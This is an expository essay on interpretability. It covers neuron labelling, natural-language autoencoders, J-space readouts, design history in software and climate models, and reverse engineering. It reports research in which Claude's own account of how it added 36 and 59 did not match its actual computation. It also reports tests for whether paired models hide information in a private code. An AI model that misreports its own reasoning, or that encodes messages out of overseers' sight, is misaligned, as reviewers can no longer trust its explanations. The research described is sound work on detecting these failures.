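The museum would find its pollen network easier to understand if someone had left a written list of what each part responds to. Researchers can now produce such lists automatically. In 2023, a group at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's strongest language model, write a short English label for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Many of the labels read well, but such labels can still be wrong, so the group also needed a way to score them.

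### Scoring a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step method for labelling a neuron and testing the label. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text, with a number beside each word or piece of a word for how strongly the neuron responded to it, and writes a label such as "days of the week". Next, GPT-4 gets only the label and some passages, and predicts the neuron's response to every word. Finally, the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real responses. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

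Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. In a summary under the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, though its labels scored higher when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its work.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 labels from this top group more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each label as a claim that the neuron responds to everything the label covers and to nothing else. To test the first half, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of them (the precision). To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for words the neuron responded to and checked whether the label covered them. It covered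 50% (the recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not to "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels did better than labels paired with neurons at random, which got nothing right. But among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with better results on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1). All of them had scored at least 0.8, so the score may still be useful over a wider range, but someone who keeps only the best-scoring labels can't use it to choose among them.

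A label can score well and still be half wrong because the scoring used only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring can reveal the mistake only if one of the passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately collecting examples of whatever the label covered.

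They also had trouble deciding what some labels covered. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, because English speakers use "between" both ways. Huang and colleagues remark that such explanations often need further explanation.

### Changing the neuron to see what happens

A neuron may respond to years even though the rest of the model makes no use of its response. In the same way, a unit in the pollen network could register the pink stain without affecting any verdict. Watching the unit can't settle this, so Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' values. One of their examples uses sentences of the form "The year after 2023 is", which the model has to continue with the right year. The test goes like this:

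1. Run the model on the sentence about 2023 and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, but overwrite the neuron's value with the recorded one.
3. See whether the model now answers 2024 instead of 2001.

If the neuron carries the year, as its label implies, the answer should change. Huang and colleagues used only tasks that the model performed perfectly without intervention, so that its mistakes would not confuse the result. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested.

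This failure may mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right but the year is spread over so many neurons that changing one makes little difference. Another of their results points towards the second explanation. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the values of 16 neurons whether a word fell under a given label. It scored 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and recall when the neurons had matching labels, and 0.69 when they were chosen at random. Much of the information was apparently available throughout the layer, roughly as one would expect from superposition.

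Partly for this reason, many researchers now label features found by dictionary learning rather than single neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored some of these labels by whether they described how changing the feature affects the model's output, so a label could not pass merely by describing what activates the feature. This scoring helped with features that tests based only on the input had missed.

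### Turning an internal state into text and back

A label describes one neuron or feature, but at any moment thousands of them may matter. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to describe the whole state of one layer at once. They took the list of numbers that the layer produces at a given word and gave it to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which wrote a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, received only those paragraphs and had to reproduce the numbers. Training rewarded the verbalizer for text that let the reconstructor come close. The measure of success was

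share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 across three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The text in this procedure need not mean what it appears to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried the information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

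It is less clear how much of the text is about the model's processing. Before the main training, both copies were trained on summaries of the input the model had just read, and this alone brought the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4. A large part of the final figure may therefore come from describing the input, which anyone can read without special tools. The text also helped predict facts about the model and its input in five tests with known answers, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original input would probably do well on all five.

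Their experiments with edited text are stronger evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything further, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", turned the original and edited texts back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. The change worked in about half of the attempts, with the second line usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

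A second experiment makes it less plausible that the first edit just made the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked the model for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbalizer's text so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. Odd answers then became much more frequent than after a random change to the model's state, although the edit didn't name any number.

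The texts also contain many false statements. The verbalizer named a particular chronicle in describing a passage about Korean historical records, though the passage never mentioned it. Statements about general themes were true more often than names and quotations, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a false statement worsened the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, so the training may have done little to discourage them.

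Readers can catch these mistakes by checking the passage. A statement about what the model expects or intends has no original to check it against, so they have to test it in some other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts repeatedly included the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they confirmed the guess by finding such examples in the data.

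### What a model does and what it reports

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with what the model had done. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features and traced which features contributed to which others. They then tested some of their findings by changing features in the original model.

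They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths determine the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model had used a different one. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing in the training forced the explanation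 to match the method.

In this case, the model did a short sum in one go and explained it afterwards. A model that writes out its steps before answering may well use them. The tracing method also has limits. It works on an approximation of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, their evidence for the two paths includes the results of changing the model, while the only evidence that the model carried the 1 is its own explanation.

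### Which internal states a language model can report

The addition case raises the question of whether a model can report anything about its own processing accurately. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it can, within limits. They began with a tool for finding states that a model is ready to put into words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they worked out which small change to the numbers in a given layer would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later on. They averaged over a thousand texts, because they wanted a general readiness to use the word and not its role in one sentence. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

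J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W J h

Here h is the list of numbers in the layer, h_final is the list in the last layer, and J records how much each number in h_final changes, on average, when a number in h changes slightly. W is the table the model uses to turn the last layer into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words give a rough readout of the layer. Each word corresponds to a direction in the layer, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be expressed with a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

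The readout can contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", "spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap redirected the answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. In another experiment, they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about whether someone had implanted a thought in it. The model named lightning at the point where its answer called for the thought, not earlier.

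The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations, but most of what the model can report depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by splitting the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of the variance, and everything else. They scaled the two parts to the same size and used each to try to change which sport, country or animal the model named when asked to think of one. The part inside the J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

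A model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. The clearest evidence comes from tests that give it the same passage with different tasks. In one set, the passage was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the model's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In the other, the passage had lines of a certain length, and they swapped the direction for each number in the forties with the one for the matching number in the sixties.

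| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
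| Continue the text, breaking the lines | about the right place | no change |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. Number words were almost entirely missing from the readout when the model only had to continue the text, although it must have tracked the line length somehow to break the lines correctly. The number words appeared once the model was asked about the length. The word "Spanish", however, appeared about equally often in all the language tasks, even those in which swapping it made no difference. As with Huang's neurons, a state can carry information that the model doesn't use for the task.

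When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model could still classify texts and pick out answers from a passage, but under the heaviest suppression it failed nearly every two-step question. It did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the written steps held information it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

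When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. But these numbers don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. A model may therefore be able to report the result of a step correctly and still be wrong about the method, though Gurnee and colleagues did not test this by asking the model for its method.

The line-length tests also show that what a model cannot report about itself may still be easy for other people to describe. "It keeps track of how many characters are in the line" is a clear English sentence, even though the information it describes stayed out of the J-space.

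The tool can only identify concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and the first third of the layers yields almost nothing, for reasons they don't know. The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on the model's words, so its effect on what the model reports is not very surprising. It is more informative that the J-space also matters for reasoning the model never writes down.

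Most of the evidence also comes from the company that built the models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work from outside the company in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and say the report changed partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Neither independently repeats the main experiments.

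### Teaching a concept that has no name

In a 2025 PNAS study of AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues had to find and test concepts that, unlike the states in the J-space, came without words attached. They looked for directions in the network's internal states that separated the line of play it selected from worse lines it had evaluated. They discarded directions that they could also explain with patterns from human games. Then they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each remaining concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

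The four grandmasters first solved chess puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played and the continuations it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first, and they had learned from positions and moves, without definitions of the concepts.

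With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the test was fair for its purpose, because the players had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen.

Hewitt and colleagues have tried teaching in the other direction, by giving a language model a new word for a concept that people already have. Their first experiments, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, produced one word that controlled the length of the model's answers and another that made repeated answers more varied. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and a slightly different group trained words for flattery and incorrect answers, among other things, then asked the model to define them in ordinary English. To test a definition, they substituted it for the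 new word in a request and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

Some definitions passed this test although no person would have guessed why. When a word was trained on very short answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack" answer did make the answers shorter. Many of GPT-4's labels for neurons had the opposite fault, since people could read them easily but changing the neuron had little effect. To be useful to a later user, a description must pick out something that makes a difference in the model, and a reader must be able to tell from it what to expect.

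The concepts in these experiments were also mostly chosen by the researchers, who could already name them. The experiments show that a new word can add a human concept to a model, but they are weaker evidence that the same method can extract an unfamiliar concept from one. The AlphaZero study is better evidence that unfamiliar concepts can be extracted, but it did not use words to do so.

### How accurate does an explanation need to be?

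Even the best descriptions are partly wrong, so whether they are good enough depends on what people want them for. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that scientists can learn from approximate explanations worked out after a model is trained, provided they state the limits within which an explanation holds and check its claims against evidence. Oh calls this "bounded factivity" and compares it to the way scientists already use simplified models. He restricts the argument to models that scientists train to make predictions and excludes models that generate text, so it covers the pollen network but not Claude.

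The argument works well for the botanist. If an explanation of the network points to a faint ridge on the grains of one spruce, he can look for the ridge on fresh grains. If the ridge separates the two species, it hardly matters whether the network used the ridge or something that tends to occur with it.

The museum, by contrast, needs to know about the network itself. A curator who believes that the network relies on the ridge may buy a camera that shows ridges more sharply, but her counts may get worse if the network actually relies on the colour of the stain. She could not discover this mistake from evidence about spruces. She would need a test in which someone changes the ridge or the stain and checks whether the network's verdict changes.

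Oh also defends these explanations by comparison with human experts. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasons they give, yet people trust experts with a good record. This is true, but the record is of their judgements, not their explanations. A chess player who wins most of her games may still be wrong about why she made a move. Likewise, Claude's right answer to 36 + 59 is no reason to believe its explanation that it carried the 1. The comparison therefore supports relying on a model's outputs much more than it supports relying on the accompanying explanations. Oh's requirement that explanations be checked empirically is a better defence, provided that the check covers the claim people intend to use.

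He also excludes methods that do no better than chance, and cites research by Bilodeau and colleagues in which many popular methods did no better than that. Scientists therefore can't use his defence to decide in advance which explanations to trust. Doing better than chance also isn't enough for every purpose. GPT-4's best labels easily beat random ones, and a researcher might use them to find neurons worth studying, but it would be a mistake to edit a model based on them.

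Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers have focused too much on explaining single outputs. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model around one case to show which parts of the input mattered most for the output. Other methods find a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, for instance to someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time. But even many such explanations aren't enough to predict how the system will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

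One proposal is to study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into smaller tasks, look for the parts that carry out each one, interfere with those parts, and work out how they fit together. The proposal's example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. An explanation of that one output might highlight the label without showing why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can expect other written labels to cause trouble too.

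The experiments with Claude support this approach, at least for narrow behaviours. The account of the two addition paths and the tests on line length both came from interfering with the model, and they revealed things that the model's own reports or a list of influential words would not have shown. The work is easier than biology in one respect, because researchers can record every unit in a network, run the same input twice, and change a single number between the runs.

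But Kästner and Crook want to know how a system works as a whole, so that people can anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Gurnee and colleagues studied a structure that matters for many tasks, but say they can't predict whether a given task will depend on it. Kästner and Crook also grant that their approach may take far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method. A museum would need a good reason to put that much work into its pollen counts.

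If it did, the work could begin without the developer or her photographs, because interfering with a network takes only the weights, a working program and some grains to run through it. This might show that the network relies on the pink stain, but it would be harder to show why. When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the researchers could trace the behavior to mismatched questions and answers because they still had the training data.

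## Does understanding a system require knowing how it was designed?

The museum could find out by experiment that its pollen network relies on the pink stain, but it still wouldn't know whether the developer had noticed the stain and had a reason to accept it, or had never noticed it. People disagree about how much such facts matter to understanding a system. The best arguments on both sides draw on ordinary computer programs, in which somebody wrote every line on purpose.

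### What programmers know about their own programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is the knowledge in their own heads. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

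His main example is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group A handed over the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, and agreed to give advice. Several of the plans group B sent for review made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw this immediately and suggested easy solutions that used the existing facilities. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

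Naur concludes that a program's makers know more about it than any document can record. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. To make a good change, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already handles. He thinks nobody can write rules for such resemblances, just as nobody can write rules for recognising a face or a tune.

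Naur therefore says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone asks for a change and nobody knows how to make it sensibly. By this definition the museum's pollen program is dead, although it counts grains every day. He calls it strictly impossible to revive a program from its documents alone, and advises a new team to throw away the old program text and solve the problem from scratch.

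The compiler case is good evidence that the documents were not enough for group B, but weaker evidence that no documents could have been. Group B had the relevant facts in its files and failed to see that they applied. A few worked examples of earlier extensions might have helped, since people do learn to recognise tunes from examples. Naur also hedges on revival, saying that it is costly and may give the new team a different theory from the one the original programmers had. But if the new team can predict what the program will do and change it safely, it understands the program, even if its theory is different.

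### Tuning, kludges and entrenchment

Group A at least understood its own compiler. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that the makers of global climate models may not understand their own models in one important respect. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers add a parameterization, a simpler sub-model that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in each box. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, gives the example of a setting that controls how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers adjust this value until the model matches known observations, rather than working it out from the behaviour of water molecules.

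An invented example shows how such adjustments accumulate. Suppose clouds really cover 60% of a region and reflect 50% of the sunlight that reaches them. They then reflect 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the region's sunlight.

1. **Tuning.** The clouds in the model are too bright and reflect 60%. With the right cover the model would send back 36%, but satellite measurements give 30%. The modellers lower the moisture setting until the cover falls to 50%. Since 0.5 × 0.6 is 30%, the model now matches.
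2. **Kludging.** Another group borrows the model to study hurricanes and finds too few clouds over warm seas. It doesn't know how the first group tuned the model, so it adds a correction that increases the moisture there. Programmers call this a kludge, a clumsy fix that works in the situation at hand and that nobody could justify in general.
3. **Entrenchment.** Years later a third group measures the brightness of clouds properly and corrects it to 50%. The model now sends back only 25%, so an accurate correction has made it worse. If the group raises the moisture setting to compensate, the forgotten hurricane correction produces too many clouds over warm seas.

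The old error has become hard to remove because other parts depend on it, which the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment. The cover is 50% and the hurricane correction exists because the brightness used to be wrong, so a newcomer who knew all of cloud physics still could not make sense of them. For this reason, Lenhard calls simulation models historical objects. The history of real models is harder to untangle because a single cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen settings, and modellers tune each one while taking the others as given.

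Lenhard and Winsberg add that the sub-models act on one another continually while the model runs, so modellers can't test each one separately and add up the results. They call this fuzzy modularity. They argue that, for all these reasons, climate scientists lack "analytic understanding", meaning that they cannot tell how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. As evidence they cite projects that compare climate models from different institutions. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, was meant to trace strengths and weaknesses to particular sub-models. Its organisers later conceded that the comparison had revealed errors they could not explain, and the planners of later projects postponed this goal or largely dropped it.

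### Climate modellers who trace errors anyway

O'Loughlin replies in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that modellers quite often trace errors to components. In 1995, for example, Gleckler and others examined fifteen models whose results implied that the ocean carried heat northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that models disagreed about them. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat transport came out in the right direction. The same approach would work in the invented example, where a separate measurement of cloud cover would give 60% and show that the model's 50% was wrong, even though the total matched.

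When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their climate model new emissions data, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the parts that simulate clouds as the main cause.

Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the scientists found a faulty part but did not establish how much of the error it caused. O'Loughlin finds it unclear what would satisfy them, and a simple example supports him. Suppose a model has 70% cloud cover and 60% brightness, so it reflects 42% of the sunlight instead of 30%, an error of 12 points. If the modellers first correct the cover to 60%, the total falls by 6 points, and correcting the brightness to 50% removes the other 6. If they correct the brightness first, it removes 7 points and the cover only 5. There is therefore no single right answer to how much of the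 error each part caused, even though the model has just two parts and we know everything about both. If analytic understanding requires fixed shares, people can lack it even for very simple models with no history. Climate scientists often have it if it only requires finding the faulty parts and repairing them.

O'Loughlin also objects that the argument is about single models while the evidence comes from comparisons of many. The models of the 31 groups in the 1989 project differed in dozens of ways at once, and knowledge of how each group had tuned its model mostly stayed within that group. That could explain the disappointing results even if every group understood its own model perfectly. The project also led to 26 smaller diagnostic studies, several of which found sources of error.

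These cases refute the claim that nobody can trace errors in climate models. They are much weaker evidence against what Lenhard and Winsberg also claim, that tracing errors is extremely difficult, since 300 runs is a lot of work for one fault. Scientists are also more likely to publish an error they have explained than one they have given up on, so we can't infer from a list of successes how often they fail.

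Some of the successes even support Naur. In one, scientists compared four models of what would happen if people sprayed sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. One model gave different ozone losses because it left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the sulphate particles. The scientists could identify the cause because they knew each model in detail. O'Loughlin thinks this kind of diagnosis probably depends on expert background knowledge, some of it tacit, and recommends that developers take part in such comparisons. If he is right, the model can be understood despite its kludges, but losing the people who know it well may make that nearly impossible.

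A record of changes can replace some knowledge of how a system was designed. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues) describes a climate model, CESM2, that warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases. Researchers noticed the fault when the model became unstable in a simulation of the last ice age, a problem its predecessor did not have. They put back the older component for the tiny particles in clouds, and the model behaved as expected. They then found that the new component contained wrong values for the concentration of particles. To trace the fault, they needed the old component but didn't need to remember why it had been replaced.

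### A design history that never happened

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the computer scientists David Parnas and Paul Clements thought that a partly invented design history could help later programmers more than a true one. They accept that no real project moves in orderly steps from requirements to finished program. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers discover important facts halfway through and have to backtrack. Designers also often reuse software built for another purpose. Parnas and Clements still advise writing the documents that an orderly process would have produced. These set out what the program must do, what each module is responsible for and how the modules connect. Whenever someone changes the program, they should rewrite the documents as if the change had been part of the original design.

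Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics. A mathematician often finds her first proof through a tortured search, but she publishes a simpler one because her readers care whether the theorem is true, not how she found it.

Parnas and Clements also have an explanation for Naur's second case, a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on it for years and could think of no further documents that would help them, while the customers' programmers kept getting into difficulties despite full documentation. Parnas and Clements observe that people who have lived with a system for years take its major decisions for granted and write down only the small details they are afraid of forgetting. The fault-finders may therefore have been the wrong people to ask. If designers write the documents early and use them throughout the project, newcomers need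 not depend completely on the old staff. The evidence for this is a single requirements document, for software on the A-7E aircraft, which testers and maintainers were still using years after it was written. That evidence is about as limited as Naur's, and nobody in this dispute cites an experiment comparing teams with and without such documents.

Parnas and Clements still record every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons, but they leave out the order of events and the mistakes along the way. In the cloud example, a good document would state that the modellers lowered the moisture setting to offset clouds that were too bright, but it wouldn't need to mention that this took three weeks and two wrong guesses.

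A tidy account does harm when an invented reason replaces the real one. Suppose the pollen developer merged two willow species because she had few photographs of one, but in her documents she gave the more respectable reason that the grains look alike. A curator with plenty of photographs would never think of separating them. The comparison with mathematics fails here, because a reader can check a polished proof without knowing how the mathematician found it, but the curator can't check the reason for the merger by examining the program.

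### Understanding things that nobody designed

Biologists understand a great deal about hearts without any design documents. In 1628 William Harvey estimated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains. The body couldn't make blood that fast, so the same blood had to come back. He tied cords around people's arms to see which way it flowed in the veins. He was able to work this out without knowing anything about evolution.

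Engineers call this kind of work reverse engineering. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as reconstructing a hidden structure from its visible traces or effects. People start with what the whole thing achieves, guess what each part contributes, and then block or alter the parts to test the guess.

The method depends on an assumption about purpose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, and an investigator who thought the sound was its purpose would misunderstand the valves. Investigators can ask a machine's makers what it is for, while biologists studying an organ can appeal to natural selection. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a sound.

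Assuming that every detail has a purpose is also risky. One of the nerves to the human voice box runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and runs back up to the throat. This detour, which is several metres long in a giraffe, serves no known purpose. Anatomists explain it by our descent from fish, in which the same route was direct. A surgeon only needs to know where the nerve runs, but explaining why it runs there requires knowing its history. Lenhard notes that the biologist François Jacob expected history to matter more as things become more complex, because physical constraints do more to shape simple things.

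People can learn how a thing works, and often how to repair it, without knowing how it came about. But they need its history to tell a useful feature from a leftover. For example, the hurricane correction in the cloud model looks like physics to anyone who doesn't know why it is there.

### When a language model is part of the failure

Engineers also use reverse engineering to learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators read the flight recorder, reassemble the wreckage and work backwards to what went wrong. They don't always need to be certain of a cause before guarding against it. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, who thought that being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough.

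Schliesser argues that this way of learning works less well when a language model is part of the process that failed. Suppose a company has a model summarise its inspectors' reports. One summary leaves out a cracked valve, and a boiler bursts. Investigators can find the summary and see how it misled a manager, but they can't be confident about which instruction or internal state of the model led to the omission, so they don't know what to change. He adds that organisations will redesign their work around such models, removing steps that people could once follow, and that the models have no equivalent of a flight recorder.

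One reader, Kenny Easwaran, commented that people who rely on human experts face much the same opacity. Schliesser agrees and says this is part of his argument that language models intensify an old problem rather than create a new one. Another reader pointed out that people can investigate odd behaviour by making up related test questions. This is a good reply, because the company can't send the same inspector back to the same boiler with his memory erased, but it can give the model the same report a hundred times with one sentence changed, provided it kept the report, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

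The comparison with flight recorders also needs qualification. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can save every number it computes, which is far more than a flight recorder holds. But nobody has labeled most of those numbers, whereas engineers chose what a flight recorder measures and know what airspeed means. A company that rents access to a model may not get the numbers, and the supplier may replace the model before the investigation starts. Schliesser's argument is well supported in that situation, though much of the difficulty comes from missing records and would remain even if researchers learned to read the model's internal states.

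### Nobody chose the weights

Naur's three tests give odd results for the developer of the pollen network. She can explain how its inputs and outputs relate to the world, but not how its other parts do. Asked why one of its twenty million weights is 0.031, she can only answer that the optimiser moved it there while reducing the loss, and she would have to say the same about every other weight. She can respond well to a request for a change, such as adding a new species, but she would do it by collecting photographs and retraining the network rather than changing any weights by hand.

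The engineer who trained the model had a theory, in Naur's sense, of its training, but nobody ever had one of its weights. When she leaves, her theory can be lost, including why she chose the objective, where the photographs came from and which ones she threw out. She had reasons for all of these decisions, and transparency laws require some developers to write such reasons down.

The optimiser's work resembles an extreme form of the tuning Lenhard describes, because it adjusts every weight to suit the network as a whole. One part of the network can therefore come to offset another's errors, as the low cloud cover offset the bright clouds. No one can remember what an optimiser did to twenty million weights over thousands of steps, whereas somebody may remember making the first adjustment in a climate model.

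Developers can still design some parts of a network to do a known job, and O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend that climate scientists build networks this way. They cite Beucler and others, who trained three networks to imitate how a detailed climate model handles rising moist air. The first had no physical constraints. The second was penalised in training for violating laws such as the conservation of energy. The third had layers that prevented violations, apart from rounding errors. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like the one in its training data, but the other two were more accurate in a climate four degrees warmer. Anyone who has read the third network's design can point to the layers that make it conserve energy, whereas in the second network that tendency is spread over the weights in some unknown way.

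Knowing the design also helped researchers look for the cause when a weather-forecasting network became unstable at forecasts of ten days or more. They suspected the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that in its usual form treats the map of the world as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join up. This treatment goes wrong near the poles, and a later network used a version made for spheres. The researchers could identify this likely cause because a person had put the step there and they knew its assumptions.

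Both examples concern parts that somebody designed. People have to reverse engineer everything else in a network, as Harvey did with the heart. O'Loughlin and colleagues also include such a case, a network that generates pictures, in which researchers found groups of neurons that control whether trees or doors appear, although nobody had assigned them that role. Networks are harder to reverse engineer than hearts because the objective specifies a purpose only for the network as a whole, and because superposition means that a single unit may contribute to several tasks at once.

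The museum would do best with both kinds of knowledge. Experiments could show a curator that the network relies on the stain. She could then learn from the developer's notes that all the alder slides came from one collection, which would explain why relying on the stain worked so well in training. To find out whether the network had first learned to recognise alder by its pores and only later switched to the stain, she would also need checkpoints from training.

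## What does the record of training show that the finished model does not?

If the developer had saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from different moments in training), the curator could run each one on the same alder slides twice, once in colour and once in grey. If the early checkpoints recognised the grey grains and the later ones didn't, the network had at first relied on a feature other than colour, such as the pores, and had later stopped relying on it.

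### Leftovers of training

The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that people who examine only finished networks tend to invent pleasing purposes for what they find. She compares them to Europeans before Darwin, who believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest was honoured to have a guest. Once naturalists considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, they could see that the cuckoo was tricking the other bird.

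A structure in a network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like simple programs that guess the next word from the last few, and they show patterns of grammar only later. Parts that a model needed in the early stage could survive in the finished network without doing anything. Other structures might be side effects that never did anything. Others might have mattered only because something else could not have developed without them, as complex eyes could not have evolved without light-sensitive cells.

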